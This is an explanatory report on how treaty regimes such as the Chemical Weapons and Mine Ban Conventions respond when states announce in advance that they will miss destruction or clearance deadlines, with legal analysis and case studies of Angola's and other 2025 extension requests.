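# How self-reporting treaty regimes handle states that say in advance they will miss a deadline

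## What it means to report a missed deadline in advance

Many treaties set a date by which each member state must finish a task, such as destroying its chemical weapons, clearing its minefields or ending its use of a substance that damages the ozone layer. Members rely largely on each state's own reports to track its progress. Occasionally a state reports, sometimes years ahead, that it will miss the deadline.

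In April 2006 the United States asked the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to extend its final deadline for destroying its chemical weapons to 29 April 2012. The US ambassador, Eric Javits (2006), said in *US Chemical Weapons Conv, Destruction Deadline* that his government had chosen that date because it was the latest the convention allowed. He added that, on current projections, the United States did not expect to meet it.

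Javits was making an extension request, which is a formal application for a later deadline under a clause that allows one. He was also giving advance notice, which is a party's statement before a deadline that it will miss that deadline. He was describing anticipated non-compliance, a breach that had not happened yet but that the state could already date.

A self-reporting regime is an agreement whose members supply most of the information used to judge their compliance. Members usually file periodic reports, often yearly, with a secretariat, the permanent staff who check the reports and prepare the meetings. A committee examines difficult cases and questions the states concerned, and a review meeting of the parties makes the decisions. The names and powers of these bodies vary widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this description only partly, because it also has inspectors who watch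 the destruction of weapons. But inspectors can only count what a plant has already destroyed, so the other members need the owner's projections to learn when the last plant will finish.

Announcing in advance that a deadline will be missed is easy to confuse with missing a report or missing the deadline itself. Suppose a state must clear its minefields by 2030 and report every April. If it files nothing one April, it has missed a report, but whether a state files on time does not show how much land it has cleared. If mined land remains after 2030, it has missed the deadline. If it announces in 2027 that it will need until 2034, it has not yet missed a report or the deadline.

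Only the announcement in 2027 leaves the other parties time to change the outcome by providing money, equipment or a better plan. It also gives them evidence of a breach before one has occurred, which puts the announcing state in an awkward position. Treaty law determines whether they may act on that evidence.

### The law before the due date

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. Article 26 obliges parties to perform in good faith every treaty in force between them. Article 27 bars a party from using its own domestic law to justify not performing, as the extract in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) shows. This matters because late states often have domestic reasons. Javits, for instance, cited the time it had taken to get permits and consent for destruction plants. Such a reason may well persuade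 a review meeting, but domestic permit rules do not release a state from its deadline.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention governs how the other parties may respond to a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Missing the final deadline in a treaty whose purpose is destruction would probably qualify, though a delay of a few months at the end of a nearly finished programme is a harder case. In a treaty with many members, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it, either for the defaulting state alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach radically changes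 every party's position.

All of these remedies presuppose a breach. In a dispute about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice considered whether an expected breach is enough. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of locks and power stations. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work. Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute, "Variant C", which involved damming the river on its own territory and sending most of the water into its own power canal. Construction of the dam began in November 1991. The following April the Czechoslovak prime minister refused to suspend the work, but wrote that the two governments could still settle their differences before the river was dammed, which he said would be on 31 October 1992. On 19 May Hungary gave notice that it was terminating the treaty, effective six days later.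 Czechoslovakia dammed the river in late October and diverted 80 to 90 percent of its water.

So Hungary knew what was coming and roughly when. It lost on this point all the same. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the judges held that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty only when it diverted the water. Until then it had been building works on its own soil that it could still have abandoned had the two sides agreed, and which did not predetermine its final decision. Preparing a wrongful act, in the judges' view, is different from committing one. Hungary had therefore terminated in May over a breach that took place in October, and the judges called the termination premature and denied it legal effect. (They added that Hungary's own earlier breach had prejudiced its right to terminate, and would have done so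 even if the diversion had come first.)

Hungary's six days' notice did not help its case either. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a party that wants to terminate, suspend or leave a treaty on one of the convention's grounds must notify the others, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted these rules, wanted a safeguard against states claiming a ground for termination as a pretext to drop an inconvenient obligation, according to its commentary in ILSA's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*.

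In some countries' private law, if a party to a contract definitively refuses in advance to perform it, the other side can treat the refusal as an "anticipatory breach", terminate the contract and sue for damages. In its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the International Law Commission found no apparent equivalent in international law. It noted, however, that repudiation counts as a material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and that a state can repudiate a treaty before performance is due.

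The wording of an advance notice matters legally. A state that writes "we will finish in 2034, not 2030" still accepts the obligation. If it writes "we will not do this", it has arguably repudiated the obligation and given the other parties grounds to act at once. Javits clearly avoided repudiation by committing his government to destroying the entire stockpile and to looking for ways to meet the 2012 deadline after all.

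The Danube ruling fits late destruction or clearance imperfectly, because diverting a river happens on a particular day, while missing a deadline is a failure to act that builds up over years. The result may be certain long before the date, for example if a state has two years left and has not built a plant. Under the judges' own test, conduct that predetermines the outcome might then be more than preparation. The International Law Commission offered no formula for deciding this and left it to the facts and the content of the particular obligation. Treaty drafters can avoid most of the argument by setting intermediate deadlines, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for 1, 20 and 45 percent of a stockpile. A state that misses one of those without an extension has committed an actual breach before the final deadline arrives.

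### When a late state has an excuse

A state can escape responsibility for a breach by showing force majeure, but the conditions are narrow. Under Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made performance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk. An earthquake that wrecks the only destruction plant might qualify. More common reasons for delay, such as a late start, cost overruns or slower progress than engineers projected, probably would not, because they usually make performance difficult rather than impossible and the state usually helped cause them.

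Hungary argued necessity, impossibility and a fundamental change of circumstances, and the International Court of Justice accepted none of them as a ground for ending the treaty. Its ruling on necessity is the most useful for deadlines. The court held that necessity can relieve a state of responsibility for not performing, but the treaty is only dormant, and the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. On impossibility, the court recalled that the governments negotiating the Vienna Convention had considered making serious financial difficulties a ground for terminating or suspending a treaty, and had decided against it. A state that has run out of money for demining still has to clear the mines, though it may have some excuse for being late, depending on the facts.

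### Why the others rarely answer in kind

If one country in a trade agreement raises a tariff that it promised to cut, its partner can raise one too. The partner recovers some of what it lost, and the first country has a reason to reconsider.

Suspending obligations in response makes little sense in a disarmament treaty. If one state is late in destroying its nerve gas, a neighbour that suspends its own obligations gains the right to keep or make nerve gas. The world then has more of it, and the late state is no nearer to finishing. The Danube judges similarly observed that Czechoslovakia could have invoked Hungary's breach to terminate the treaty, but "this would not have brought the Project any nearer to completion". The objection is stronger for landmines, because most of the people who step on newly laid mines would have no connection with the state that fell behind.

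Suspension has a serious rationale. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of agreements in which one material breach changes every party's position, because a state that has disarmed may face a neighbour that has not. A right to suspend could matter a great deal if the neighbour is hiding weapons or building new ones. The case for suspension is much weaker against a state that has declared its stockpile, is destroying it under inspection and has said when it expects to finish.

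International law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to push a wrongdoer back into compliance. They need not mirror the original breach, but the International Court of Justice listed conditions for them. The target must have already committed a wrongful act, the injured state must have called on it to stop or make reparation, and the effects must be commensurate with the injury. The measure must also aim to induce compliance, and so must be reversible. When a state honestly reports in advance that it will miss a deadline, the first condition is not met, because the wrongful act has not yet occurred.

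### The five responses

States can write the consequences of a breach into a treaty. Article 60 leaves such provisions untouched, and the International Law Commission noted that states may even agree that a breach will have only the consequences they specify, instead of those under the ordinary rules. Most consequences for a late state come from provisions like these. The other parties have five possible responses, which they can combine.

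| Response | What the other parties do | What the late state still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | Grant a later date under a clause in the treaty | The full obligation by the new date, with no breach at the old one |
| Excuse | Accept that circumstances relieve the state of responsibility for being late | The full obligation once the obstacle has gone |
| Supervise | Agree a time-bound plan (a schedule of quantities and dates) and require extra reports or visits | The full obligation, and a breach that continues after the deadline until the work is done |
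| Penalise | Withhold rights, money or trade, or take countermeasures | The full obligation, plus the cost of the penalty |
| Accept withdrawal | Let the state leave under the treaty's exit rules or by general consent | No further performance, but any liability it incurred before leaving |

Parties can extend a deadline or agree a plan as soon as they receive an advance notice, but they generally cannot impose penalties until there is an actual breach, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a party can no longer invoke a breach as a ground for suspending or terminating a treaty if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or acquiesces in this by its conduct. Parties that endorse a late state's new plan may therefore lose the right to suspend or terminate the treaty over that delay, and would do well to state in the decision which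 rights they reserve.

Withdrawal is the response that the other parties can control least. A state may leave if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. The state can revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. According to its commentary in ILSA's text, the Commission knew that revocable notices would make planning harder for the other parties, but thought it more important to encourage states to change their minds. A state that expects to be late would avoid the breach altogether by leaving before the deadline, so a severe penalty for lateness could push some states out of the treaty instead of making them comply sooner.

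The choice among these responses depends partly on why one thinks states fall behind. People who take the managerial view attribute most breaches to a lack of capacity or clarity, and think reporting, help and persuasion are the best remedy. They would treat an advance notice as a request for assistance, and would worry that punishing it would teach other states to keep quiet.

Supporters of the enforcement view think states meet demanding obligations only if they would lose more than they gain by breaking them. In their view, if a state can file a notice without losing anything, and the notice softens the reaction to its lateness, it has less reason to be on time.

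Another worry is ceremonial compliance, in which a state meets the formal requirements of an obligation, such as filing a report, without changing its conduct. A state could give honest notice on time, receive its extension, and give notice again five years later having cleared hardly any more land.

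## How treaties write deadlines and extension clauses

A state can receive repeated extensions only if the treaty allows them. An extension clause is a kind of escape clause, a provision that lets a party depart from an obligation temporarily, under stated conditions. After setting the deadline, drafters first decide whether to include an extension clause, and treaties on fairly similar subjects differ widely on this.

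The table compares six obligations in four treaties: the Chemical Weapons Convention; the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines; the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area; and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer.

| Obligation | Time allowed | Extension | Who decides | What a request must contain | When time runs out |
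|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: destroy stockpiles | 10 years from the treaty's entry into force | To year 15 at most; request due by year 9 | Conference of all members, on the Executive Council's recommendation; two-thirds if consensus fails | Length, detailed reasons, destruction plan | No further extension; general powers over non-compliance, up to referral to the UN |
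| Mine Ban Convention, Article 5: clear mined land | 10 years from entry into force for that state | Up to 10 years, renewable | Meeting of the parties, by simple majority of those voting | Length, reasons, state of the programme, means, obstacles, effects on people and the environment | No specific consequence; general compliance article |
| Mine Ban Convention, Article 4: destroy stockpiles | 4 years, same clock | None | Nobody | Not applicable | As above |
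| Convention on Cluster Munitions, Article 3: destroy stockpiles | 8 years from entry into force for that state | Up to 4 years; more only in exceptional circumstances | Meeting of the parties, by simple majority of those voting | Length, reasons, plan, quantities held, destroyed and remaining, yearly rate | No specific consequence; general compliance article |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, Article 4: clear land | 10 years, same clock | Up to 5 years, renewable | As above | Length, reasons, area found, cleared and remaining, work done and planned, obstacles, effects | As above |
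| Montreal Protocol: phase out substances | Fixed calendar dates, later for developing countries | None for individual states, though the parties can exempt essential uses | Meeting of the parties decides how to respond; its rules of procedure set the majority | No request; a state can report itself in writing and explain the circumstances | Non-compliance procedure |

None of these treaties sets an automatic penalty for missing the final deadline. The other parties must rely on general compliance provisions, which leave them a good deal of discretion.

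### Clocks, filing dates and votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the ten-year destruction period ended on 29 April 2007 for every state that had joined by then, however recently. Libya joined in early 2004 and declared 23.62 tonnes of chemical agent, according to *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007). The first intermediate deadlines had passed before it joined, so it had to request new ones that same year. The mine and cluster munitions treaties avoid this problem by counting each state's deadline from the date the treaty enters into force for that state. The Convention on Cluster Munitions entered into force for Somalia on 1 March 2016 (Analysis Group for Article 4 Extension Requests, *Analysis and Draft Decision of Somalia's Deadline Extension Request under Article 4.1*, 2025), so Somalia's clearance deadline fell in March 2026. The drawback is that neither treaty has a single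 date by which every state should have finished.

A filing date forces a state to give advance notice. Requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention had to arrive by 29 April 2006, and the US request that Javits announced came that month. A fixed window can also cause problems, as it did for Albania. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes of agent it had discovered on its territory. It expected to finish destroying the agent in May or June 2007, a month or two late, but filed no extension request. Kelle explains that only the full Conference could grant one, and that the Conference would not meet until late 2007, after the work was over. Albania was therefore in "technical non-compliance", and the Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 members, told it to correct this and report back in June. A drafter could avoid this problem by letting the smaller body grant extensions of a few months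 between Conference sessions.

Under the mine and cluster munitions treaties, a simple majority of the states voting can grant an extension, so one hostile neighbour cannot block it. Refusing an extension leaves the state in breach and the land still uncleared. The Convention on Cluster Munitions therefore explicitly allows the parties to grant less time than a state requested and to propose benchmarks. It also requires states to file their requests at least nine months before the meeting, which leaves time to question the plan.

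### Why using the clause should cost something

The theory of escape clauses comes mostly from trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government facing a surge of imports could temporarily break its tariff commitments, but its partners could expect compensation. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), modelled why governments would agree to this. Each government knows that domestic pressure may someday make compliance unbearable, but not when. An escape clause lets it suspend compliance during that period without destroying the agreement. If the penalty for using the clause is too light, governments use it constantly and the agreement is worth little. If the penalty is too heavy, they abandon the agreement instead. In this model, the institution's main job is to verify that the escaping state has accepted the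 agreed penalty, not to impose it by force.

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), argued that negotiators should want more flexibility when they are less certain about the future. They distinguished between clauses that let one member adjust to a shock without changing the agreement and clauses that let all members renegotiate it. Deadline extensions are the first kind.

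In an example with invented numbers, ten states join a clearance treaty, and each values membership at 100. Finishing on time costs eight of them 40 each. The other two discover far more contamination than anyone expected. Finishing on time would cost each of them 150, but finishing with extra years would cost 60. Any of the eight that delays unnecessarily saves 15 by putting off the spending. Each late state causes 20 in harm to the others, and each state that leaves and stops clearing causes 80.

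With no clause, the two unlucky states leave, because staying would give them 100 − 150, which is less than the 0 they get by leaving. If the treaty has a clause, using it carries a burden *c* in paperwork, inspections or embarrassment. An unlucky state that uses the clause gets 100 − 60 − *c*, so it stays if *c* is below 40. An ordinary state gets 60 by finishing on time and 75 − *c* by using the clause to finish late, so it abuses the clause if *c* is below 15. The clause therefore keeps the unlucky states in and the ordinary ones on time only if *c* is between 15 and 40.

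| Cost of using the clause | Eight ordinary states | Two unlucky states | Total harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Late | Late | 200 |
| 25 | On time | Late | 40 |
| 50 | On time | Leave | 160 |

(These numbers make a cheap clause look worse than an expensive one. If each departure did more than 100 of harm, the ranking would flip.)

The example so far leaves out the option of staying in the treaty and missing the deadline without asking for an extension. If a state loses 30 by openly breaching the treaty in this way, an unlucky state will prefer a breach to any clause that makes it lose more than 30, and the workable range shrinks to between 15 and 30. If a state loses less than 15 from a breach, no clause can work, because even the ordinary states gain by being late without asking. An extension procedure therefore depends on what happens to states that ignore it, which supports the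 enforcement view even in a treaty that relies on cooperation.

Renewals can make extension requests worthwhile for an ordinary state. Suppose the first request imposes a burden of 25 on the state, but each renewal imposes only 10, because the state can reuse its old paperwork and nobody is surprised any more. An ordinary state that asks four times then gets a benefit of 60 for a total burden of 55. A drafter who allows renewals should probably make the later ones harder to get than the first.

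Trade theory applies imperfectly here because a state can raise a tariff and lower it again, but it destroys a stockpile only once. Trade partners can also accept market access as compensation, whereas a fine on a poor state would come out of the budget that pays its deminers. A better burden would fall mainly on states that could have gone faster. A detailed account of land cleared and money spent each year does this, since it is tedious for a state that has tried hard but awkward for one that has not.

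In December 2006, the Chemical Weapons Convention's members required nearly all the states with extensions to report progress every 90 days, on top of their annual plans and reports. The United States and Russia also offered to host visits by Executive Council representatives starting in 2008, with at least one visit to each relevant facility. Kelle thought the visits could also benefit the hosts. If either state missed its extended deadline by only a few months, the visits could help confirm that it had done everything possible.

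### A cap, renewals or no extension

A hard cap on extensions suits a task whose size is known, such as destroying a chemical weapons stockpile that is stored in identified depots and has been declared by weight. The cap protects other members from endless postponement and gives officials in a state that is behind schedule a date that their finance ministry cannot postpone.

A capped extension works badly when a state already knows that it needs longer than the cap. The United States and Russia had declared about 98 percent of the roughly 70,000 tonnes of agent held by the first four declared possessors. Kelle cites an estimate that by late 2006 the United States had destroyed somewhat over 40 percent of its highest-risk weapons and Russia about 16 percent. Both received the maximum extension, to April 2012, and both missed it. South Korea, India and Libya received earlier dates, in 2008,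 2009 and 2010. The date in the American and Russian requests was therefore just the cap, and did not show when they would finish. Javits had volunteered his government's doubts, but the treaty required a plan only for the extension period. A drafter who wants a cap should also require the state's best estimate of when it will finish, even if that date is after the cap.

Renewable extensions make more sense when nobody can measure the task at the start. Mauritania finished clearing cluster munitions in September 2013 but discovered more contamination in 2019, according to an earlier edition of the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Overview of Article 4 (clearance) deadlines*. A hard cap would treat a state that makes such a discovery the same as one that has done nothing. For minefields, the Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2023) also lists previously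 unknown contamination among the reasons states give for delay, along with insecurity, difficult terrain and lack of money.

Extensions risk becoming routine. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation reports that most states clearing land under the Mine Ban Convention have asked for at least one. Cambodia's original deadline was the start of 2010. In December 2025 the parties approved its third extension, which runs to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). That could be reasonable, given how many mines Cambodia's wars left behind. But the number of extensions doesn't show whether a state is working as fast as it can or has got used to asking for more time.

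A deadline with no extensions suits a short, countable task that the state controls, such as destroying the mines in its own army's depots. If the treaty allows only four years, a ministry cannot plan on a fifth. But a state willing to admit that it is running late cannot request an extension, so the other parties may not examine its plan until it is already in breach. Several states have missed the four-year deadline for stockpiled mines. The parties to the Montreal Protocol partly remedied this problem by keeping the dates fixed but letting a state that cannot meet them report itself and agree a plan for returning to compliance.

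### The cluster munitions record

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a useful test because its parties apply similar clauses to two quite different tasks. All 41 states that had to destroy stockpiles have finished, according to the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). Some used extensions, and the last two, Peru and South Africa, finished in 2024.

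Clearance has gone much worse. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Overview of Article 4 (clearance) deadlines* (2024) covers 18 affected states. Two finished before the treaty bound them, and South Sudan has until 2034. That leaves fifteen whose first deadline has passed. Five met it, including Croatia and Montenegro, which both finished in July 2020 with about a month to spare. The other ten needed more time, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina has since finished. (The draft review document gives a larger total of 28 affected states, 18 of them finished, but the same ten outstanding.)

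The drafters tried to make these extensions tighter than those for mines by halving the maximum length to five years and limiting requests to the time strictly necessary. These limits have brought states back for examination more often, but do not seem to have made extensions rare. Chile's deadline moved from June 2021 to June 2022, then to June 2023 and then to June 2026, and Chile applied again in 2025. Frequent requests are not always a bad sign. For mines, the Committee on Article 5 Implementation recommends that a state with poor data request only enough time to survey the land, then return with a proper plan.

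The difference between stockpile destruction and clearance suggests that the task matters more than the wording of the clause. A state can count the shells in a depot, but it may find new bomblets in a field that nobody had suspected. But Mine Action Review's *2026 results of LAP monitoring* (2026) notes that the parties acknowledged in their 2021 action plan that earlier action could have avoided several of the requests. Some of the ordinary states, in the terms of the example, had probably found the clause easy enough to use.

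More recent delays are harder to blame on the affected states. The United States froze foreign assistance in February 2025, and the grant terminations that followed reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Making the extension clause more burdensome to use would not have cleared more land in those countries.

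Generous extensions also cannot keep a state in a treaty when its objection has nothing to do with time. Lithuania's withdrawal, which took effect on 6 March 2025, was the first from a humanitarian disarmament treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Lithuania had no clearance left to do, so it had no use for an extension clause.

The parties held their third review conference in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026. They adopted a plan of 43 actions for 2027 to 2031 that emphasizes domestic resources and more predictable outside funding, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. Nine of the ten states still clearing have extended deadlines, all within about five years of the conference. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) describes a Mine Action Review assessment that nine contaminated states could finish by 2031 with enough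 money. Seven of those nine already have extensions. The other two states with extensions, Iraq and Laos, are not on the list. Their deadlines fall in 2028 and 2030, so both will need more time if that forecast is right.

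## Requesting more time under the Mine Ban Convention

In 2006, three years before the first clearance deadlines, the parties to the Mine Ban Convention agreed on a procedure for extension requests. The procedure adds a yearly calendar of letters, questions and written analyses to the short extension clause in Article 5. Most of the paperwork is public, so anyone can follow a request from the first reminder to the final conditions.

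### From the reminder letter to the decision

The treaty lists what a request must contain but does not name anyone to examine it. The parties therefore asked states seeking more time to file at least nine months ahead of the last meeting before their deadline, and assigned a group of member states to analyse each request in writing. The annual meetings take place in late November or early December, so the usual filing date is 31 March. At first all 17 states on the convention's coordinating committee analysed the requests. In 2014 the parties passed this work to the smaller Committee on Article 5 Implementation, according to that committee's 2023 review, *Extension Request process*. The members in 2025 were Algeria, Norway, Thailand and the United Kingdom.

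The Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Activities and Priorities for Implementation* (2025) gives the calendar for that year. On 22 January the committee wrote to Croatia, Ecuador and Oman to ask whether they would finish on time. Oman answered in March by declaring its clearance complete. Croatia replied that it was on track for its deadline of 1 March 2026. In *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid congratulated Croatia on finishing. Ecuador wrote on 7 June that it would miss its 31 December deadline because of unforeseen national circumstances, and filed a request for more time the same day. Ecuador might well have given notice later without the committee's letter.

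On 23 January the committee also wrote to fourteen states whose deadlines fell in 2025 or 2026, reminding them to file extension requests by 31 March. The convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, posted the requests online as they arrived. The committee then asked outside experts, including the demining charities HALO Trust and MAG, for comments. These organisations often know the minefields better than diplomats do. Some also earn money from the programmes under review, so their reports on conditions in the minefields are probably more reliable than their views on funding.

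States that need more time present their requests informally at a June meeting in Geneva. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Programme* (2026) gives each state seven or eight minutes and anyone who wants to respond three. Most of the examination therefore happens in writing. The committee sends questions, the state answers and often revises its request, and the committee is supposed to finish its analysis by mid-September. The full meeting decides in November or December.

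Besides the contents the treaty lists, the parties now ask for each request to include a detailed work plan with costs for each year, and a plan for teaching people in affected communities how to avoid mines. The committee reported in its 2023 review that some requests arrive without a work plan, and that this is common among states that did not use the available templates or ask for help.

### Angola's third request

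Angola's original deadline was 1 January 2013. The parties extended it by five years and then by another eight, to 31 December 2025. For the second extension, Angola undertook to deal with all 1,465 mined areas (221.4 million square metres) in its national database, according to *Terceiro Pedido* (2025), the full extension request from ANAM, the government's mine action agency.

It did not manage this. The progress it reported falls into three categories that matter for judging any clearance programme. A state "cancels" land when a non-technical survey (interviews, records and visits) finds no evidence of mines. It "reduces" land when teams with detectors or machines check part of an area and rule out mines there. It "clears" land when deminers search it and remove what they find. All three count as releasing land, but cancelling is far cheaper and faster than clearing.

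| Angola's mined land | Areas | Million square metres |
|---|---|---|
| In the database at the second request | 1,465 | 221.4 |
| Cancelled since January 2018 | 300 | 70.1 |
| Reduced or cleared since January 2018 | 650 | 77.8 |
| Left in 2025 | 965 | 57.1 |

The columns do not add up. Taking 950 released areas from 1,465 leaves 515, but 965 remain, so about 450 entries must be new or come from splitting old ones. Angola explained that earlier surveys had not covered the whole country and that communities had since pointed out more mined land. By area, the subtraction leaves 73.5 million square metres, well above the 57.1 million reported. Angola's *Request for an extension of the deadline* (English summary) attributes a reduction of 15.6 million to redrawing areas that an old survey had overestimated. That accounts for almost all of the difference without counting any land in the new entries.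 There may be an innocent explanation, such as the new areas being very small. The committee asked Angola how it had found new areas, but its analysis does not reconcile the totals.

Angola requested five more years on 28 March 2025, three days before the filing deadline. On 27 June the committee sent Angola questions on fifteen matters. Angola replied on 5 August and attached a revised request.

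The committee's most useful question was why Angola's new targets were so much lower than those in its previous plan, which had called for about 20 million square metres a year. Angola answered that much of its earlier progress had come from cancelling land, that little was left to cancel, and that it now expected to release about 10 million square metres a year. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Analysis of the request submitted by Angola for an extension* (2025) records the exchange and lists the new yearly targets.

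| Year | Planned release (million m²) | Planned total | Total at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 10 |
| 2027 | 14.5 | 27.1 | 20 |
| 2028 | 12.8 | 39.8 | 30 |
| 2029 | 12.3 | 52.1 | 40 |
| 2030 | 4.9 | 57.1 | 50 |

At the rate Angola expects, it will still have about 7 million square metres left at the end of 2030 and will finish around September 2031. That rate looks realistic. After January 2018, Angola released between 10 and 11 million square metres a year, excluding cancelled land, and 96 percent of what remains is confirmed minefield that it cannot cancel through a desk review.

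A more pessimistic outside estimate comes from the Landmine Monitor, an annual study by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It put actual clearance at 5.9 million square metres in each of 2021 and 2022, according to Club of Mozambique (2023). At that rate, clearing the remaining land would take almost ten years.

The same study forecast in 2023 that Angola would miss its 2025 deadline by at least three years, while Angola maintained that it was making every effort to meet it. Angola gave formal notice in March 2025, when the procedure required it. The filing date depends on when the parties meet, and a state that learns earlier that it will be late has no duty to tell them, so two years can pass in which it might have received help.

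Angola's request puts the cost at $176,913,701.60, which is exactly 57,068,936 square metres multiplied by $3.10 per square metre, the maximum average rate Angola had agreed with the demining organisations. When the committee asked for a breakdown into staff, equipment, logistics, monitoring and overheads, Angola answered that state funding covered all of these for the public operators and gave the $3.10 rate for the charities. A flat rate is a reasonable first estimate, but land in the south-east probably costs more than average to clear because the mines there contain so little metal that they are hard to detect. The budget does not show donors how much more.

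Money may not be the main obstacle. The Angolan government said it had approved $240 million for 2025 to 2028, more than the total in its request, though the payments depend on treasury reserves and must also cover administration. One of Angola's ten reasons for being late was that the state's own demining units had put national reconstruction projects ahead of the areas in the database. Some of that work was surely valuable, since roads and power lines also need demining, but the state still chose where to send its teams.

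Angola recorded 421 casualties during its previous extension, including 151 deaths. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines told the June meeting that the country still had about 60 casualties a year, many linked to collecting scrap metal (ICBL, 2025).

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that the parties unanimously granted Angola the full five years in December 2025. They acknowledged that Angola had not kept its main earlier commitment, to finish by its deadline, and praised its progress in establishing how much contamination remained. They asked Angola to report every 30 April on eleven subjects, including land cancelled, reduced and cleared. They also asked for an updated work plan by 30 April 2028, with yearly projections, the organisation responsible for each area and a detailed budget. The committee had described Angola's plan as ambitious. The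 parties called it "workable" and did not mention that its targets exceeded the rate Angola expected to achieve.

The parties worded these conditions as requests, writing that "the Convention would benefit from" the reports and the plan, and attached no consequence if Angola fails to send them. The 2028 plan could still be useful, because Angola will by then have two full years of results. If Angola has released about 20 million square metres by the end of 2027 instead of the planned 27 million, the parties will know almost three years ahead that it cannot finish by 2030.

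### The other requests of 2025

The parties took decisions on fourteen requests at that meeting.

| State | Request received in 2025 | New deadline | Next plan or request due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 28 March | 31 December 2030 | April 2028 |
| Argentina | 11 March | 1 March 2029 | None |
| Burkina Faso | 30 April | 31 December 2028 | None |
| Cambodia | 7 April | 31 December 2030 | April 2027, April 2029 |
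| Colombia | 31 March, in part | 31 December 2030 | April 2028 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 10 June | 31 December 2028 | April 2026 |
| Ecuador | 7 June | 31 December 2027 | Next annual meeting |
| Ethiopia | 31 March | 31 December 2030 | April 2028 |
| Nigeria | 13 May | 31 December 2028 | April 2027 |
| Senegal | 3 November | 1 March 2027 | Full request, March 2026 |
| South Sudan | 30 May | 9 July 2030 | April 2028 |
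| Tajikistan | Mid-October | 31 December 2026 | Full request, March 2026 |
| Türkiye | 28 March | 31 December 2030 | April 2028 |
| Zimbabwe | 1 April | 31 December 2030 | April 2028 |

They refused none. Twelve states received the date they had asked for, and Senegal and Tajikistan received one year each.

Only five of the fourteen requests arrived by 31 March, and Colombia's was incomplete until June. Zimbabwe's request was a day late, which hardly matters, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo's was ten weeks late, so the committee lost almost half of its time for questions and analysis.

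Senegal submitted its fourth request on 3 November, four weeks before the meeting opened, although the committee had written to it in January and August and met its representatives in June. The committee had no time to analyse the request and instead sent the parties three paragraphs of observations (Committee on Article 5 Implementation, *Observations on the request submitted by the Senegal under Article 5*, 2025). Its analysis of Angola's request runs to 33 paragraphs. The committee recommended a one-year extension so that Senegal could file again by 31 March 2026 and go through the full procedure. The parties treated Tajikistan's request, filed in mid-October, the same way.

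A one-year extension was probably the best decision available. A refusal would have put Senegal in breach on 1 March 2026 without producing a plan, and a longer extension would have rewarded it for avoiding questions. Still, both states gained a year without scrutiny. The parties wrote that each had "acted prudently" by explaining the special circumstances behind the delay, which was generous to a state that filed after three reminders. Both were on the list of states with requests for 2026, so the short extensions at least brought them back.

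Mali is a more worrying case. It was among the fourteen states that the committee reminded in January 2025, and it answered that it was still collecting information and would file by 31 March 2026. The parties therefore took no decision on Mali in December. If its deadline falls before they meet again, Mali will be in breach for a time even though it told the committee that it would file later. The procedure has no short, provisional extension for a state that gives notice but cannot yet support it with data. Senegal got such an extension by filing a late request, which suggests that Mali would have done better to file a weak request than to say honestly that it was still collecting information.

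### When more time is not the remedy

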